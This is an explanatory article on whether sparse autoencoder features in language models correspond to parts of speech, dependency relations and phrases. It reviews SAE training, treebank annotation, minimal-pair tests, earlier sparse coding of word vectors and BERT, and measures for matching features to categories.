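# Do sparse autoencoder features match parts of speech, dependency relations and phrases?

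## Sparse autoencoders, treebanks and minimal pairs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into a very large set of units, called features or latents, of which only a few are active at any one word. Linguists describe the same text using parts of speech such as noun and determiner, dependency relations such as subject and object, and phrases. The question is whether SAE features match these linguistic units. Determiners are a convenient test case because English has so few of them. An SAE might have one feature that fires on "the", "a", "this", "every" and all other determiners, and on nothing else, or it might have a separate feature for each determiner and none for the class. A structural feature fires on a grammatical category or position across many different words, while a lexical feature fires on one or a few word forms,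 whatever their grammatical role.

Sparse autoencoder features need not match linguistic categories. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that a linguistic category results from a combination of lexical, morphological, syntactic and distributional properties, and that a single feature need not capture the whole combination.

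### From a token to a vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each token, so "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The model's layers then revise these vectors. In each layer, an attention mechanism computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and mixes in information from the relevant ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with "river bank", where a high attention score between the two words brings information from "river" to "bank" and settles which sense applies. A second component of the layer then transforms each token's vector separately.

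After every layer, the model has one vector per token, called the activation vector. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. These models process text from left to right. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", the vector at "keys" can carry information about "The" and "keys", and perhaps some prediction of what will follow, but the model has not yet processed "are" or "old".

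### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore give each property of the text its own direction and represent more properties than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active property can look like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if the properties are rare, since they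 are seldom active together. In one toy model, five properties had to share two dimensions. When they were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. The device itself is older than language models: early SAEs, as *Position* (2025) recounts, worked on images and produced features such as edges. Researchers now run a language model over a large amount of text, collect its activation vectors at one chosen place, usually the output of one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild them. The language model itself stays frozen. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

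$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector at one token. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result, *z*, has one number for each feature, which is how strongly that feature fires at this token. The decoder has one direction in activation space for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction, *x̂*. Each feature therefore has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token.

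The length of *z* is the dictionary size, the number of features in the SAE. Researchers choose this number, and their choices vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons, while Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million on GPT-4. Some features stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues found that this can happen to up to 90% of features without countermeasures, so the dictionary size may overstate the number of features in use.

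Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which sets the penalty's weight. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three features fire at "cabinet", with strengths 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty is then 3.0 times λ. Six features with a strength of 0.5 each would give the same penalty, although twice as many are active, so the penalty only approximates a count of active features. It also pushes every strength towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* =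 3 at most three features can fire together, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

There are two reasons to expect sparsity to give features that a person can understand. First, without it, as Solinsky and Pakhomov explain, the task has a trivial solution. The SAE has more features than the activation vector has numbers, so it could copy each number into its own feature and leave the rest empty, and the result would be as opaque as the original. A limit on how many features may be active rules this out. Second, if the activation vectors really are sums of a few directions out of a large set, sparsity makes it possible to find out which directions went into a given sum. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, cite earlier experiments and proofs that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the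 directions that generated the data.

Low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not prove that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with only one active feature per token could rebuild every vector perfectly by laying its directions densely across the space, yet it would reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

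It is also unclear which features would be the right ones. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, which would make grammatical categories natural candidates. They hesitated because a network might rely on properties that nobody understands yet. They tentatively used a different definition: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, whether "determiner" is a feature is an empirical question.

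The training loss contains no term for grammar, and it may favour features for single words over features for word classes. A dictionary with a single feature for "the" uses one active feature for that word, while a dictionary with separate features for determiners and definiteness uses two. This is one reason why broad features may split or fail to fire as dictionaries grow.

### One sentence and its labels

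The linguistic categories in this comparison come from treebanks, which are corpora whose sentences have part-of-speech tags and a syntactic analysis that people have checked. The two most relevant annotation traditions are Universal Dependencies (UD) and the Penn Treebank. UD is an open community project that applies the same conventions to many languages. The Penn Treebank is an English corpus, built between 1989 and 1996, whose phrase brackets and tags became a model for much later work.

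Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts words into 17 classes. It separates open classes such as NOUN, VERB and ADJ from closed ones such as DET (determiner), ADP (adposition, which in English mostly means preposition) and AUX (auxiliary), and a few classes, such as punctuation, are neither. The distinction matters for determiners because a handful of lexical features could cover a closed class completely, whereas new nouns appear all the time.

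UD also links each word to another word, its head, and labels the link. The exception is the root, the word on which the whole sentence depends. For "The keys to the cabinet are old" the annotation looks like this, with the Penn tags alongside:

| Word | UD tag | Penn tag | Head | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | DT | keys | det (determiner) |
| keys | NOUN | NNS | old | nsubj (subject) |
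| to | ADP | TO | cabinet | case (case marker) |
| the | DET | DT | cabinet | det (determiner) |
| cabinet | NOUN | NN | keys | nmod (nominal modifier) |
| are | AUX | VBP | old | cop (copula) |
| old | ADJ | JJ | none | root |

Universal Dependencies makes "old" the head of the sentence and "are" its dependent, which may surprise anyone who learned grammar at school. Its page *cop* gives the reasons. Many languages, Russian among them, often have no verb in such sentences, and even informal English can drop it, as in "Email usually free if you have Wifi". Making the adjective the head keeps the analysis the same with or without the verb. This is a convention, and a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes the copula the head, as the discussion page *Head change for copula* notes. "Keys" is the subject in both analyses, but in SUD it would depend on "are" instead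 of "old".

The Penn Treebank groups words into phrases instead. In its style the sentence has these brackets:

```
(S (NP-SBJ (NP (DT The) (NNS keys))
           (PP (TO to)
               (NP (DT the) (NN cabinet))))
   (VP (VBP are)
       (ADJP-PRD (JJ old))))
```

Each pair of brackets encloses a constituent, a group of words that forms a phrase. S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, PP a prepositional phrase, VP a verb phrase and ADJP an adjective phrase. The suffix -SBJ marks the subject, and -PRD marks a predicate that is not a verb phrase. The subject here is the noun phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which contains a smaller noun phrase, "The keys".

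A part-of-speech tag belongs to one word, and a feature has one value at each token, so the two are easy to compare. A dependency relation joins two words and a constituent may cover a dozen, so it is much less clear on which tokens a corresponding feature should fire.

The choice of scheme matters even for tags. The Penn tagset has 36 tags for words, against UD's 17. Penn tags "are" as VBP and "is" as VBZ, a third person singular present-tense verb, while UD tags both as AUX and records number in a separate layer. A feature that fires on "are" but not on "is" therefore follows a distinction that the Penn tags make and the UD tags don't. Penn also has a tag TO for the "to" of infinitives, and according to Universal Dependencies' *POS tags*, older treebanks use it for the preposition too. In those treebanks, a feature that fired on every "to" would match a part-of-speech tag perfectly and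 still be a lexical feature. The Brown Corpus, an earlier tagged collection of English, had special tags for the forms of "be", "do" and "have". *The Penn Treebank*, by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, explains that the Penn project dropped these because anyone can recover the distinction from the word itself.

Some of the labels also depend on judgment. The Penn Treebank annotators corrected the output of automatic taggers and a parser by hand, and the guidelines let them give a word more than one tag when they could not decide its part of speech.

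Treebanks label words, but models produce vectors for tokens, and a long or rare word may be split into several. Bondielli and colleagues use GUM, a UD treebank of English with about 252,000 tokens from many genres. They take the features at the first token the model produces for each word, because they argue that the word's identity first becomes available there. This is debatable in a left-to-right model, where the vector at the first token cannot contain information about later ones. Once vectors and labels are aligned, researchers can choose among several competing measures of how well they agree.

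### Probes and minimal pairs

A probe is a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, trained to predict a label such as DET from activation vectors or feature strengths. If it succeeds on new sentences, those inputs contain information about the label, but this does not show how many features hold the information or whether the model uses it.

To find out about use, researchers need a piece of behaviour that depends on grammar, and minimal pairs supply one. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not:

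- The keys to the cabinet are old.
- The keys to the cabinet is old.

The nearest noun before the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would favour "is". To favour "are" for the right reason, a model has to connect the verb with "keys", which the treebank marks as the subject.

A language model gives a probability to each token in view of the tokens before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

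$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$$M = \log P(x_{\mathrm{good}}) - \log P(x_{\mathrm{bad}})$$

The preference margin, *M*, is positive when the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the example, the first five words are the same, so their contributions cancel, leaving the difference at the verb plus any difference in how likely "old" is afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after "The keys to the cabinet" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.02, and that "old" is equally likely after either. Then *M* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Both sentences are very improbable, as nearly all sentences are, but this doesn't matter because *M* measures only the difference between their log probabilities.

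The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. Hardy and Padó divide it into 13 phenomena. Some are close to the example, such as agreement between subject and verb or between determiner and noun. Others concern reflexive pronouns, when words like "ever" may appear, or which places a question word can move from. A model's score is usually the share of pairs with a positive margin. To study a feature, a researcher can ablate it, which means setting it to zero while the model processes both sentences, and measure how much *M* changes.

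## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors and BERT before 2023

Researchers split word representations into a few interpretable parts well before they trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Even the earliest results included grammatical categories, but few of these studies tested for them systematically.

### Independent components of word contexts

Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, started from counts of neighbouring words. They gave each word a list of 2,000 numbers, which recorded how often it occurred next to various common words. They then decomposed these lists with independent component analysis (ICA), an algorithm for separating mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking in one room. ICA treats the observed numbers *x* as a mixture of hidden sources *s*:

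$$x = As$$

The algorithm receives only *x* and estimates both the mixing matrix *A* and the sources, assuming that the sources are statistically independent and not normally distributed. Most word counts are close to zero and a few are large, and on data like this ICA tends to describe each word with only a few clearly active components. It therefore favours sparsity, as the L1 penalty in an SAE does, but there were far fewer components than the 2,000 input numbers.

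In a small trial, Honkela and colleagues extracted ten components for 100 words from a mailing list and inspected them by hand. Several components followed grammar closely. "Model", "network" and "problem" shared one component, and their plurals had that component plus another. Possessive pronouns shared a component, and "can", "may" and "must" had their own, with no link to other verbs. But the component whose strongest words were the determiners "a" and "the" also contained "and" and "or", so it matched no part of speech. Ten components may have been too few, which is how Honkela and colleagues explained similar mixtures elsewhere.

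A larger experiment compared the components with tags from the Brown Corpus. It used 58 word categories and the 10,000 most frequent words that appeared in both the corpus and a collection of Project Gutenberg books. For each pair of categories, such as adjective and base-form verb, Honkela and colleagues looked for the two components that best told them apart. In an invented example, a word has the value 3 on the "adjective" component and 0.5 on the "verb" component. The word adds 2.5 to the score if it is tagged only as an adjective, and subtracts 2.5 if it is tagged only as a verb. A word with both tags adds its distance from zero, and a word with neither subtracts it. The final score is an average over all words and all pairs of categories.

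ICA scored higher than singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the directions along which the data vary most. In this comparison, ICA only rotates the space that SVD finds, so both contain the same information, and a classifier with access to all components would do about equally well with either. ICA scored higher because its individual components lined up better with individual tags. The scores are hard to interpret because both methods had negative averages, probably because most words belong to neither of any two categories and therefore count against the score whenever they are active.

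ICA also starts from random values, so a component found in one run might not appear in another. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, later found that only some components of word vectors had a recognisable meaning, but that these components were stable across random starts.

### Sparse codes for word vectors

By the mid-2010s researchers had better material than raw counts. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn a dense vector of perhaps 300 numbers for each word from the company it keeps in a large corpus. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned such vectors into longer, sparser ones by minimising

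$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 + \tau \lVert D \rVert_2^2$$

Here *xᵢ* is the vector of word *i*, *D* is a dictionary of directions and *aᵢ* gives the weight of each direction in *xᵢ*. The first two terms are the reconstruction error and L1 penalty of an SAE, and the third keeps the directions from growing too long. The main difference from an SAE is that sparse coding has no encoder, so the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem to find *aᵢ* for each word, whereas an SAE computes its feature strengths in one step.

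Faruqui and colleagues expanded each 300-dimensional GloVe vector to 3,000 dimensions, of which 91% were zero, leaving about 270 active per word. They used a word intrusion test to check whether the dimensions made sense to people. Judges saw four of the top words on a dimension and one word that ranked low on it, and had to pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Accuracy rose from 57% with the original vectors to 71% with the sparse ones.

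But a coherent group of words doesn't always share a grammatical category. One of their clusters mixed singular and plural nouns ("dress", "shirt", "shirts" and "pants"), and another mixed adjectives with a noun ("upscale", "affluent" and "clientele"). Their only test of syntax used three-word noun phrases from the Penn Treebank. A classifier decided whether the first two words belong together, as in "(blood pressure) medicine", or the last two, as in "local (phone company)". Accuracy with GloVe rose from 77.9% to 82.3%. The classifier used all the dimensions of all three words, so the result doesn't show whether any single dimension corresponded to a phrase structure.

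In *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, Berend (2016) used sparse codes for part-of-speech tagging. He learned 1,024 directions for each language and told a tagger only which directions were active, and their signs, for the current word and its immediate neighbours. With a coarse set of 12 tags, the tagger reached an average accuracy of 94.44% on treebanks of 12 languages, including 97.20% for English and 85.93% for Turkish. The sparse codes therefore preserve a lot of information about word classes. But the tagger could combine many directions and use the neighbouring words, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single direction matches a tag.

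Other work focused on meaning. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) limited how many directions each word could use, much as the TopK rule does in an SAE, and called the directions "discourse atoms". In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) thought a fixed number unsuitable because words differ in how many components they need, so they went back to an L1 penalty. They allowed only non-negative strengths and learned 1,000 "word factors" from 300-dimensional vectors.

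Some of these factors were plainly grammatical. The top words of one were "strongest", "funniest", "largest" and dozens of other superlatives, which makes it a structural feature in the sense used here. Other factors matched the past tense or singular forms, and often several of them fired on the same words. The vector for "won" combined factors for matches, awards and sports with one for the past tense. Zhang and colleagues could not identify a meaning for a little under 10% of the factors.

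They named factors by reading the top words, but they also tested them by using them to change vectors and solve analogies. Adding the superlative factor to the vector for "good" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "best", even though "best" is not formed by adding "-est" to "good". For the analogy "dancing is to danced as enhancing is to what?", plain vector arithmetic returned "enhance" instead of "enhanced". When they also required the answer to score higher on the relevant group of factors, accuracy on grammatical analogies with GloVe vectors rose from 72.6% to 79.8%. This is better evidence than a list of words, although the test used known pairs of word forms, not words in sentences.

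In fastText vectors, which build a word partly from short strings of letters, "sing" had an unusually high value on a factor they called "present tense". This happened because "sing" contains "ing", so a factor with a grammatical label was responding at least partly to spelling.

### One vector per word or one per occurrence

All of these methods use static vectors, meaning one vector for each word form, so "drink" has the same vector in "to drink" and "the drink". The vector reflects a mixture of all the word's contexts in the training corpus. Sparse coding can separate this mixture, as when Zhang and colleagues split "apple" into factors for fruit, dessert, organism and technology. But every occurrence of "apple" has all four factors, so "apple" in a recipe still has the technology factor, and no improvement in the dictionary can change that.

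Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "drink" is a verb in 60 of 100 sentences and a noun in the other 40. Its static vector is the same in every sentence, so a factor for verbs must fire on all 100 or on none, and it makes at least 40 errors. A static vector can therefore at best match the list of classes a word may belong to, or its most frequent class. WordICA's comparison used such a list, crediting each word with every tag it had anywhere in the Brown Corpus. Berend's tagger could do better only because it also received the neighbouring words.

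The layers of a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, update each token's vector based on the surrounding text. These contextual vectors for "drink" can differ after "to" and after "the", so a feature can fire on one and not the other. Comparing a feature with a treebank token by token makes sense only with contextual vectors.

### Transformer factors in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to contextual vectors. They used a 12-layer BERT model with 768 numbers per vector and left its weights unchanged. They assumed that each vector is a sparse sum of directions, which they called transformer factors, plus a little noise:

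$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

The columns of Φ are the factors, and α contains their strengths. To learn both, they alternated between two steps. With the factors fixed, they found the strengths for a batch of 200 vectors by minimising the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, as in an SAE. Then they fixed the strengths and adjusted the factors to reduce the reconstruction error, keeping each factor's length at or below 1. Repeating this 200,000 times took about two days on one graphics card.

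In the second step they gave frequent words less weight, because "the" and "a" would otherwise dominate the batches. This is sensible if the aim is to cover the vocabulary, but it also means that errors in representing determiners affected the dictionary's training less than the frequency of determiners in text would suggest.

Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all layers, whereas an SAE usually covers one. Each BERT layer adds its changes to the vector it receives, so they expected information from early layers to persist in later ones. To see where a factor emerged, they averaged its 1,000 largest strengths in each layer. Low-level factors peaked in the early layers and then declined slowly. Mid-level and high-level factors rose gradually and peaked after layer 6. The curves could not separate these two groups, so Yun and colleagues read the examples to decide whether a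 factor depended on a phrase or on a longer stretch of text. They supported these judgments with LIME, which masks random words to estimate how much each contributes to the factor's strength. One high-level factor responded to repeated passages, and another to the opening of a biography.

The best evidence for a grammatical distinction concerns a low-level factor for "left". Before the first layer, its top examples included "left" as a verb and as a direction. By layer 4, the top 1,000 examples were all "left" in the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues checked this on sentences from the Brown Corpus, comparing those in which annotators had tagged "left" as a verb with those in which it had another tag. The factor's average strength was the same for both groups at the start, differed at layer 2 and differed more at layer 4. They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the verb from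 the factor's strength alone. Of the cases it classified as verbs, 97.2% were verbs, and it found 95.8% of all the verbs. Its combined score of 96.5% was slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging, though the regression only had to decide whether "left" was a verb, while the tagger had learned to tag every word.

This factor depends on grammatical role, so it is not purely lexical. But its strongest responses are all to one word form, so it would miss almost every other verb in a treebank. It is also unclear whether the factor follows part of speech or meaning, because the two nearly coincide for "left". BERT also has an advantage here because it processes the whole sentence at once, so the vector at "left" can draw on the words that follow.

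Yun and colleagues reported similar factors for "mind" and "light" as nouns and for "park" as a name, but did not test them against annotated text. The examples for "light" only partly support its label, since they include "a light-brown Volkswagen", where "light" is not a noun.

For mid-level factors, they inspected the 200 strongest examples in several layers and counted how many fitted a description. For a factor described as lists of nouns, 8% of the examples fitted at layer 4 and all of them did at layer 8. This measures how consistent the strongest examples are, but not how many lists of nouns the factor missed.

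They tested one mid-level factor, for consecutive adjectives, more directly by rewriting a line from an album review that called the songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly". The strengths at layer 8 were:

| Text | Factor strength |
|---|---|
| Original line | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
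| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral words such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took this as confirmation that the factor detects the pattern. But a long list of neutral words produced a lower value than a line with most of the list removed. If the factor followed only the syntactic pattern, the long list should have produced the higher value. The comparison isn't perfect, because one of the neutral words, "rock", is normally a noun, but the factor seems to respond to the language of reviews as well as to strings of adjectives.

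The same doubt applies to some of the factors that they gave grammatical names without a further test. The printed examples for "past tense" are sentences such as "Rolling Stone ranked" or "Columbia Records released", and nearly all of them have a publication, critic, publisher or record label as the subject. The factor may therefore have been much narrower than its name suggests. One could check by measuring it on past-tense verbs in other kinds of text, which is easy with a tagged corpus.

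Yun and colleagues used a tagged corpus for only one factor and one word. They did not count how many factors in the dictionary matched a part of speech, or check which parts of speech had no factor. WordICA had compared a whole set of components with a whole set of tags, but only for word types. Neither comparison included dependency relations. This is partly because Yun and colleagues wanted dictionary learning to go beyond existing categories. They objected that probes can only confirm structures researchers already have in mind, and they were especially interested in factors they would not have expected from any grammar, such as one for measurements followed by a conversion in brackets.

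## What counts as a match between a feature and a category

The claim that SAE features match a category such as determiners can mean five different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The features together predict which tokens are determiners | Accuracy of a probe on all features |
| One feature matches the category | Precision, recall and F1 of that feature |
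| A small group of features covers the category | k-sparse probing, coverage |
| The group is specific to the category | Precision of the group, distinctiveness |
| The model uses the features | Effect of ablation on the model's output |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a probe may succeed even though no single feature matches the class, and a group of features can cover all determiners but also fire on most other words. Testing the last claim requires experiments such as ablation, so the measures below concern only the other four.

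### One feature at a time

The simplest test treats a feature as a yes-or-no detector that fires whenever its strength is above zero. True positives (TP) are determiners on which the feature fires, false positives (FP) are other tokens on which it fires, and false negatives (FN) are determiners on which it stays at zero. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the standard formulas:

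$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. It doesn't count the tokens where the feature is correctly inactive, which is sensible for a rare category. If one token in ten is a determiner, a feature that never fires has 90% accuracy as a determiner detector.

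Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are determiners, and 60 of those determiners are "the". Feature A fires only on 58 occurrences of "the", and feature B fires only on 24 occurrences of "a" or "an". Feature C fires on 90 determiners and on 60 tokens that aren't determiners. The ten determiners that C misses are all "the", and A fires on all ten.

| Feature or group | Determiners | Other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
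|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| A or B | 82 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| A or C | 100 | 60 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A search for the feature with the best F1 returns A, a lexical feature for "the", rather than C, the only one of the three that responds to determiners as a class. Their F1 scores differ by only 0.01, but even a large difference would not distinguish a lexical feature from a structural one, because F1 doesn't depend on which determiners a feature misses.

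Precision and recall are more informative separately. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high precision with low recall as a sign that a unit represents something narrower than the category, and low precision with high recall as a sign that it represents something broader or several unrelated things. They studied individual neurons, but the same reasoning applies to SAE features. Two of their neurons followed grammar to some extent without matching the category in the probe. One, found while probing for passive verbs, fired on all of them but also on neighbouring adpositions and some past participles. The other, found while probing for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

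The SAE itself can also cause low recall. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a feature for American cities that fails to fire on "New York" and "Detroit" because more specific features fire there instead. This is called absorption. C's ten missing cases of "the" would fit this pattern, and if absorption is the cause, C is more general than its recall suggests.

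The scores also depend on which other tokens are in the sample. C, the structural feature, fires on 60 of the 900 tokens that are not determiners, or 6.7%. In a balanced sample of 100 determiners and 100 other tokens, it would have about seven false positives. Its F1 would rise to 0.92, while A's would stay at 0.73. Balanced samples can also hide a feature's main use. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of research paper titles, but in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings.

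The strength of a match can also depend on whether the part of speech predicts the feature or the feature predicts the part of speech. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a part of speech predicts whether a feature fires, using AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, feature B gets an AUC of 0.96, because every token on which it fires is a determiner and most other tokens are not. C gets 0.79. If the feature has to predict the part of speech instead, B drops to 0.62 and C rises to 0.92. The paper covers only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which excludes very narrow features like B, but its measure would be misleading for an ordinary SAE feature.

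### Groups of features

If no single feature matches a category, a few features together might. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with k-sparse probing, in which a linear classifier may use at most *k* units. A dictionary of 131,072 features contains about 8.6 billion pairs, too many to test one by one, so researchers usually rank features by a quick score, such as the difference between a feature's average strength on determiners and on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers, each using only the units with the largest weights in the previous one. For small *k*, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset. They then trained a new classifier on the chosen units and recorded its F1 on unseen data for different values of *k*.

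In the example, adding B to A raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.90, but this improvement doesn't show how the features represent the category. A and B never fire on the same token, so the category is a union of narrower classes. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with superposition, where several units fire together and each also responds to unrelated things. They found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and many other phrases. Only the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A category can also be an intersection. A model could represent living female footballers with separate units for being alive, being female and playing football, each a poor detector of the category on its own. Checking which units fire together distinguishes a union from superposition, but not superposition from an intersection.

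Bondielli and colleagues measure groups differently. They train an L1-penalised probe for each part of speech, rank the features by their positive weights in it, and count how many they need from the top of the list. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had already ranked neurons by classifier weight. The coverage of the top *k* features for a category *c* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{tokens of } c \text{ on which at least one of the } k \text{ features fires}}{\text{all tokens of } c}$$

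and the size of the group is the smallest *k* that reaches 95%:

$$k_c^{*} = \min\{k : \mathrm{Cov}_c(k) \ge 0.95\}$$

The number of features in the group depends on how the probe ranks them. If it ranks the three features A, B, C, coverage goes from 58% to 82% to 100%, and the group has three members. If it ranks C first and A second, two are enough. The result is therefore the smallest number of top-ranked features that suffices under one particular ranking, and a smaller group may exist elsewhere in the dictionary. Even a small group may not be structural, especially for a closed class.

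Coverage is the recall of the rule "at least one feature in the group fires". Adding a feature can never lower it, because no token drops out of the group's reach. But false positives accumulate in the same way. Suppose that a group has 30 features, and that each fires independently on 10% of determiners and 1% of other tokens. The chance that at least one fires is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96 \ \text{on a determiner}, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26 \ \text{on another token}$$

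Among the 1,000 tokens, the group fires on about 96 determiners and 234 other tokens, so its recall is 0.96 and its precision is 0.29. Each feature alone has a recall of 0.10 and a precision of 0.53. The group reaches the 95% threshold even though each feature misses nine out of ten determiners and about 71% of the tokens the group fires on are not determiners.

Bondielli and colleagues had this problem when they applied the rule to short test sentences. Average recall was 0.94 and precision was 0.19. At those rates, the groups for roughly five parts of speech fired on each word, although only one could be correct. A trained classifier can do much better with the same features because it can weigh them by strength and count some as evidence against a category.

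To measure how specific a group is, Bondielli and colleagues calculate $M_{c,c'}$, the share of tokens of category *c* on which the group for category *c′* fires. They then define distinctiveness as

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

With 17 tags, the score is 1/17, or about 0.06, if all groups fire equally often on tokens of *c*. A score of 1 means that no other group fires on tokens of *c*, although Bondielli and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the group for *c* fires only on tokens of *c*. Suppose that there are only two categories, determiners and pronouns. The determiner group fires on 95% of determiners and 30% of pronouns, and the pronoun group fires on 95% of pronouns and no determiners. The distinctiveness of determiners is 0.95/0.95 = 1, even though their group fires on many pronouns. The distinctiveness of pronouns is 0.95/1.25 = 0.76, even though their group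 never fires on determiners. To measure whether a group is exclusive to its category, one would instead add up how often that group fires across all categories, or calculate its precision.

### Measures from part-of-speech induction

Researchers matched unlabelled units with parts of speech long before SAEs. In part-of-speech induction, a program sorts the words of a text into clusters without seeing any tags, and the researcher then compares the clusters with the tags in a treebank. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) compares the usual measures of how well the two match.

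Many-to-one accuracy assigns each cluster the most common tag among its tokens, then counts the tokens whose tag is correct. Several clusters may share a tag. One-to-one accuracy allows at most one cluster per tag, and tokens in any leftover cluster count as errors. It therefore penalises separate clusters for "the" and "a", which many-to-one accuracy allows.

V-measure avoids assigning tags to clusters altogether. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, define it with entropy, *H*, which is the average uncertainty about a label. With *T* for the tags and *K* for the clusters, it combines two quantities:

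$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid K)}{H(T)} \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid T)}{H(K)}$$

$$V = \frac{2 \times \text{homogeneity} \times \text{completeness}}{\text{homogeneity} + \text{completeness}}$$

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one tag, and completeness is 1 if all tokens with the same tag are in the same cluster. Here is how the measures treat the determiner example, with "determiner" and "other" as the only two tags:

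| Clusters | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's tokens, B's tokens, the rest | 98.2% | 95.8% | 0.72 |
| A's and B's tokens together, the rest | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.78 |
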